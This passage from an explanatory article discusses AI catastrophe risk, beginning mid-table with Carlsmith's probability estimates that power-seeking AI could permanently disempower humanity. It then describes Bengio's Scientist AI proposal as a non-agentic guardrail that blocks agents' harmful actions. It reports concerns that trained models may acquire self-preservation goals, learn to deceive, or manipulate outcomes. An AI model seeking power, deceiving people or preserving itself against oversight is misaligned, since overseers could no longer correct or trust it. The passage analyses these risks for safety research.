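| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 per cent. In 2022, Carlsmith added that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

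The separate steps matter more than their product, because readers can disagree with a particular one. Someone who expected tools or limited services to meet most needs might lower the second figure from 80 to 20 per cent, which would reduce the product to about 1.3 per cent if the other figures stayed the same. Omohundro's definition rules out this kind of disagreement because it does not count a system without goals as an artificial intelligence.

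Carlsmith's second premise is mainly about what people will choose to build. Planning and strategic awareness are useful, so developers have a reason to include them. He also allowed that these abilities might develop as by-products of training for other abilities, so developers could get agents without choosing to. Either route would be enough for the risk he described, without making agency part of the definition of intelligence.

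### Scientist AI

If agency is largely a choice, developers could try to build systems without it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed one such system, called Scientist AI, in "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025). It has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts work with probabilities, so if two theories fit the evidence equally well but disagree about whether a drug is safe, the answer should express that uncertainty.

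Bengio and colleagues worry that training a model to imitate or please people can give it goals such as self-preservation and teach it to deceive. They instead propose a system called Scientist AI, which would be trained to explain and predict without being given lasting goals. They think it could understand the world without being an agent. This is plausible because a theory's accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's goals, which is also why Gamez chose prediction as a measure of intelligence.

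They suggested using Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high. Scientist AI might also help people learn how to build safe agents.

The proposal faces several of the objections to tool AI. A system that cannot run its own experiments must wait for people to run them, which may make it slower at science than an agent. Its answers can also influence the events they predict. Stuart Armstrong has suggested scoring a question-answering system's answers only when nobody reads them, so that the system gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prediction. This removes one incentive to manipulate people, but a truthful prediction could still affect events, for example by starting a run on a bank.

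The 2025 paper is mainly a research plan, so it does not establish how a finished system would compare with agents. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. Even if it works, someone with access could make it part of an agent by having other software carry out its answers. The design would therefore need restrictions on its use as well as a way to keep goals out of its training.
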